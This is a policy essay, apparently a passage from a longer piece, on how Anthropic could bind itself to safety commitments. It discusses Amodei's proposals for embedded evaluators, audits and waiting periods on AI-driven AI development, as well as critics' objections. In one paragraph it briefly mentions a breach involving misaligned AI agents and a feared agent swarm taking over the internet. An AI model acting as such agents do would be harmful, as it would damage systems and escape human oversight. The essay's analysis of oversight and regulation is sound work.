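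A further argument is that clear duties reduce legal risk. Without a statute, a court decides after an accident whether the company took reasonable care, and precautions can look inadequate in hindsight. With a statute, the company knows beforehand what it must do. How much this reduces its risk depends on whether obeying the statute protects it from lawsuits. Amodei says it shouldn't, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. Under Amodei's proposal, a company would know the legal minimum but not whether a court would consider that enough. Its main legal gain would be in dealing with officials. In June 2026, officials stopped two of Anthropic's models under general export powers that had no procedure designed for AI.

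The last argument, which also underlies Rost's ratings, is that only a public authority is entitled to decide whether people should face a danger they never agreed to. The premise is that the government answers to those people and decides for reasons it can defend publicly. An outside evaluator invited by the company is not entitled to make this decision, because it has no more of a public mandate than the company.

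These arguments support binding rules at some point, but a company could still wait for Congress to impose them. The case for moving early is that the company's incentives may get worse. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, Amodei wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that companies might become less willing to disclose risks as their models grew more powerful, so legislation could become necessary to keep them doing it. A company that expects stronger temptations later should bind itself now, while it has less to give up by doing so.

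The drawback of accepting binding oversight early is that the rules may be wrong. A company could therefore start with binding commitments it is unlikely to regret, such as letting outsiders examine the evidence, and keep technical thresholds easier to revise.

### How a company can bind itself without a statute

A company doesn't need Congress to limit its own freedom, but every private method leaves it some way out.

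| Means | Who can enforce it | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Board policy | The board | Easily, by a vote at the next meeting |
| Evaluators with a right to publish | The evaluators, if they have a contract | Fairly easily, by ending the arrangement in public view |
| Contract with a customer or government | The other party | With the other party's consent, by waiting for it to expire or by paying damages |
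| Duty in the company's charter | Directors and larger shareholders | With difficulty, because shareholders have to vote |
| Following one state's law nationwide | The state, as far as its law reaches | Easily elsewhere; within the law's reach, only if the state or Congress changes the law |

Contracts protect against a company suddenly changing its mind, because it needs the other party's consent to change the terms. But a customer who wants a cheaper or less restricted model may consent. Members of the public usually cannot sue to enforce a contract between other parties. American courts also tend not to enforce a contractual penalty far above the likely loss, so a company would struggle to set one large enough to deter itself from breaking the contract.

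Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' profits. In a listed company, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over that balance only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Shareholders can also vote to change the charter, although they would profit most from weakening it. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, so it now has many more owners who may never have cared about its original purpose.

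A company that grants an evaluator the right to publish cannot take back a finding once the evaluator has released it. Voluntary reports offer less protection. Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei as conceding that, although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators can correct this only as far as their access allows.

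Following one state's law nationwide has a precedent. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet nationwide limits on car emissions that were stricter than those the Trump administration planned. They later signed binding agreements with the state. The Justice Department investigated the deal under antitrust law and closed the case in early 2020 without taking action. An AI company could likewise sign a contract with California to undergo the annual audits that Illinois will require, and California could then sue if the company stopped.

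Securities law adds a weaker constraint. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus it filed on 26 October that it had recently delayed training a new model by more than a month. Lying in a prospectus is legally dangerous, so this is decent evidence that a delay happened, but the disclosure doesn't stop Anthropic from ending the delay whenever it likes.

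### Amodei's two essays

Amodei has both asked for a law and taken some steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach, which had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

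He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and a pace of development, and that the United States seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time.

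On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The legislation would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). The table lists the five principles alongside what Anthropic says it already does.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it does |
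|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts training or using a frontier model internally, as well as at release; disclosure of serious incidents | Has begun to assess internal training and use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed bodies, with official power to block release, training or internal use | Lets outsiders test its models, without a power to block them |
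| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Hosts staff from METR |
| Limit on AI-driven AI development | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve its successors; an agency could extend it | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities | Has delayed its next model and paused general release of new frontier models |

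Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic says it wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, and that no safety incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects have continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

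Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving over 100 more, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. The pause in general releases will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei calls the steps costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but outsiders can't easily check that. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and that the company decides when it is ready. Anthropic also released updated Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. These criticisms are fair, but the new delay has the advantage of not depending on rivals. Tech Trenches says Anthropic pledged in June to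 slow down only if every rival did too.

Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the essay or the delay.

### What a waiting period costs

Amodei's most original proposal is to limit recursive self-improvement with a waiting period, which would stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next and give people time to study the new one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

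How much a wait slows a company depends on how much the new model would have sped up its research. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the company has to wait *W* days to use the new one. During the wait, it does *W* days of work at the old speed instead of *sW*. Making up the difference with the new model then takes *W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| How much faster research is with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
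|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

This is a simplification, since a company might arrange its work to lose even less, but it supports the comparison with a control rod. The wait has little effect while models are only modestly better than their predecessors, and a greater effect as AI takes over the research. According to The Straits Times, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That figure apparently compares AI help with none, so the advantage of one model over the last is probably smaller, and the top rows are closer to the present.

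Anthropic's voluntary wait may therefore set its research back by only a few days per model. Its staff still get the full 14 days to examine each model before using it to help build another, and that examination may be more valuable than the delay. But the company decides what counts as capabilities research, and safety and security work is exempt.

### Losing ground to rivals and to China

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. Google shows no sign of waiting. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, an essay by CA23 (2026) on the forum LessWrong, estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use when it matters most.

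Amodei replies that one company's good practices spread because recruits and customers reward them, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks people who accept its job offers to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Amodei says that once a few candidates have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit, which would lead rivals to overestimate its appeal. CA23, who is mostly critical of Anthropic, agrees that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

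Anthropic's history suggests that a company can show moderate restraint and still do well commercially. Amodei wrote in October that holding back its Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company a significant part of a lead of several months, according to Tech Trenches. Yet Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion by the end of November. This doesn't show that it could withstand a year-long pause, and a weaker company would lack the large business Anthropic had by then. The objection is therefore strongest against long unilateral delays. It hardly applies to a law, which would slow rivals too.

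A US law could not slow companies in China, which is one of Trump's main reasons for rejecting a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called the September essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei wants Congress to extend the American lead, which he puts at 6 to 12 months, by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access to data centres.

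The objection is weaker if new models speed up research only modestly, because the waiting periods then cause less delay. If each new model made research 1.25 times as fast, six 90-day waits would delay it by 108 days in total, which is less than even a six-month lead. If each made research twice as fast, the delay would be 270 days, which is longer than six months. Blocking a model for longer because its safeguards were inadequate could cause a far longer delay. Amodei's plan therefore depends more on export controls, or on an agreement with China, as AI improves.

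### The capture charge

Critics of regulation say that large companies want rules only they can afford to follow. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has made this argument, which matters more because his agency is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made a similar argument about Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he said that rules for companies with armies of lawyers would let the incumbents write the rules and shut everyone else out.

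The proposed duties would apply to a company like Argil only if it trained a frontier model. A new company that did so would already be spending at least tens of millions of dollars on training, and perhaps much more, so a $1 million audit would rarely stop it. But paperwork is a relatively greater burden for a small company than for a large one, and if the duties spread to cheaper models, as new regulations sometimes do, the objection to them would be much stronger.

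The waiting period is especially hard to explain as an attempt to keep competitors out. It would apply to models significantly more capable than existing ones, so it would mostly delay whichever company was ahead. A company catching up could keep using its own models without a wait. If Anthropic expects to stay near the front, it is asking for a rule that would often restrict it more than its competitors.

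Other critics fear the opposite kind of capture, in which rules are too weak to restrain the incumbents. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, warn that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", according to Common Dreams. They argue that nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will become, so officials judging models one at a time would approve some they should have stopped.

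A law that required a lot of documents and very little caution could allow both kinds of capture. A legislator could guard against this by keeping the paperwork simple and putting most of the burden into duties that slow or stop the most advanced models. Companies, including some that say they want regulation, would probably resist those duties the most.

### The price of a federal law

A company may support a weak federal law because it would remove stronger state laws. Charlie Bullock objected that the first Obernolte–Trahan draft did too little to justify preempting state laws, and he now makes a similar complaint about Anthropic. He says the company has used its power to support only one federal bill, the draft it circulated in October, which would have overridden some state laws.

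The draft included testing, outside evaluators and incident reports, so Bullock exaggerates when he says that it attempted none of the things in Amodei's essay. But the draft and the essay do conflict. The draft allowed the government to stop a model only when large-scale harm was foreseeable in the near term. A few weeks later, Amodei proposed that officials be able to block training, internal use and release whenever the risk was unacceptable. He also wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the company's lobbyists may want less than he does.

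The defence of the bargain is that a good federal law could justify preempting state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was stricter than any state law it would have displaced, and the state fines are trivial for the largest companies. A company that accepts federal preemption could therefore still end up under tougher rules.

The comparison should also include laws states have not yet passed. The November elections made stricter state laws more likely, but Trump can still veto a strict federal one. That makes preemption a worse deal for the public than it was in the summer. Mowshowitz would let federal law displace state rules on subjects such as deepfakes and content labels but not on frontier safety, which would give companies some uniformity while the public gives up less.

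### When the government is the danger

A government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it to punish a company the president dislikes. The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 made this fear concrete. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that could expose military systems to sabotage.

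Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

Some people read the dispute as a warning against giving officials more power over AI companies. Le Pogam objects more generally that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure, the regulator, and that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The dispute also shows that the government may want fewer safeguards than the company does. An agency with the power to approve models might use it to demand that companies remove restrictions the president finds inconvenient.

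But the government did all this without a frontier safety law. It used its power as a customer and rules about military suppliers, and later used export powers to stop Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Refusing to support a statute would not have protected Anthropic from either action. A statute with procedural safeguards like the FRONTIER Act's might have helped, if it also barred officials from using other powers to bypass them. Amodei asks for a clear procedure before officials can block a model, but his outline leaves the hardest part, keeping the agency independent of the president, to whoever writes the bill.

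Anthropic's restrictions on military use held because the company insisted on its contract terms when its customer wanted to drop them. The contract did not bind Anthropic to keep the restrictions, which it could have agreed to remove at any time.

### Whether the proposals are enough

The AI safety community has increasingly turned against Anthropic, and many in it think that Amodei accepts too much danger. Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the community as once the company's closest ally. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had described Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres per hour, but after reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85.

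Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI also objects to the longer legal waits. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposals would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically. The table above mostly supports him. Even a 90-day wait sets a company back only 45 days when the new model doubles its research speed, and the company works at that doubled speed afterward.

Amodei hopes that giving researchers an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks they need many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research soon and use the pause to seek an international agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

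Amodei answers that a pause is infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promises to stop if he ever comes to believe that they can't. Only the first reason depends on China, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every country joined it. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be safe, or of how he would recognise that he was wrong. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would lead Anthropic to stop.

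If Lifland is right about how much time researchers need, Amodei's rules would fail even with full compliance, but they could still be worth having. Risk assessments and evaluators inside companies would produce evidence that a later pause would need, and officials cannot enforce an agreement with China unless they can see what American companies are training. A weak law does harm mainly if it convinces people that the problem is solved or displaces something stronger. People who think the proposals fall short could therefore back them, provided they don't limit state laws.

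### Telling sincere support from strategy

A test of a company's sincerity is useful only if an insincere company would probably fail it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company is sincere. If 80 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of insincere ones would publish an essay calling for regulation, such an essay should raise the observer's estimate only to 57 percent. If 60 percent of sincere companies and 10 percent of insincere ones would back a particular strict bill, that support should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 percent.

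Supporting a rule that burdens the company more than its rivals is probably the best evidence. The waiting period burdens a company in the lead more than those behind it. Amodei's refusal to let compliance shield companies from lawsuits also fits, since the richest company is the most attractive defendant. OpenAI's requests in September 2026 are weaker evidence because they resembled what it was already doing.

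OpenAI's record suggests also testing whether a company backs a bill while legislators are undecided, and whether it still wants a federal law that leaves stricter state laws in force.

One test of voluntary restraint is who decides when it ends. Anthropic could have told METR beforehand when it planned to start pretraining and under what conditions, and let METR publish whether the company had met those conditions. It can still do this for the January date. Anthropic would give up little by agreeing if it means what it says, and it would be hard to justify a refusal by citing trade secrets, because METR's team already sees more sensitive information than a date.

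As a more direct test, Bullock wants somebody to write the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes, so that Anthropic has to say publicly whether it supports the bill. Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible, ideally in federal law, one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation, but says he would love to be wrong. If Anthropic testified publicly for such a bill while its passage was still in doubt, that would be good evidence against his prediction.
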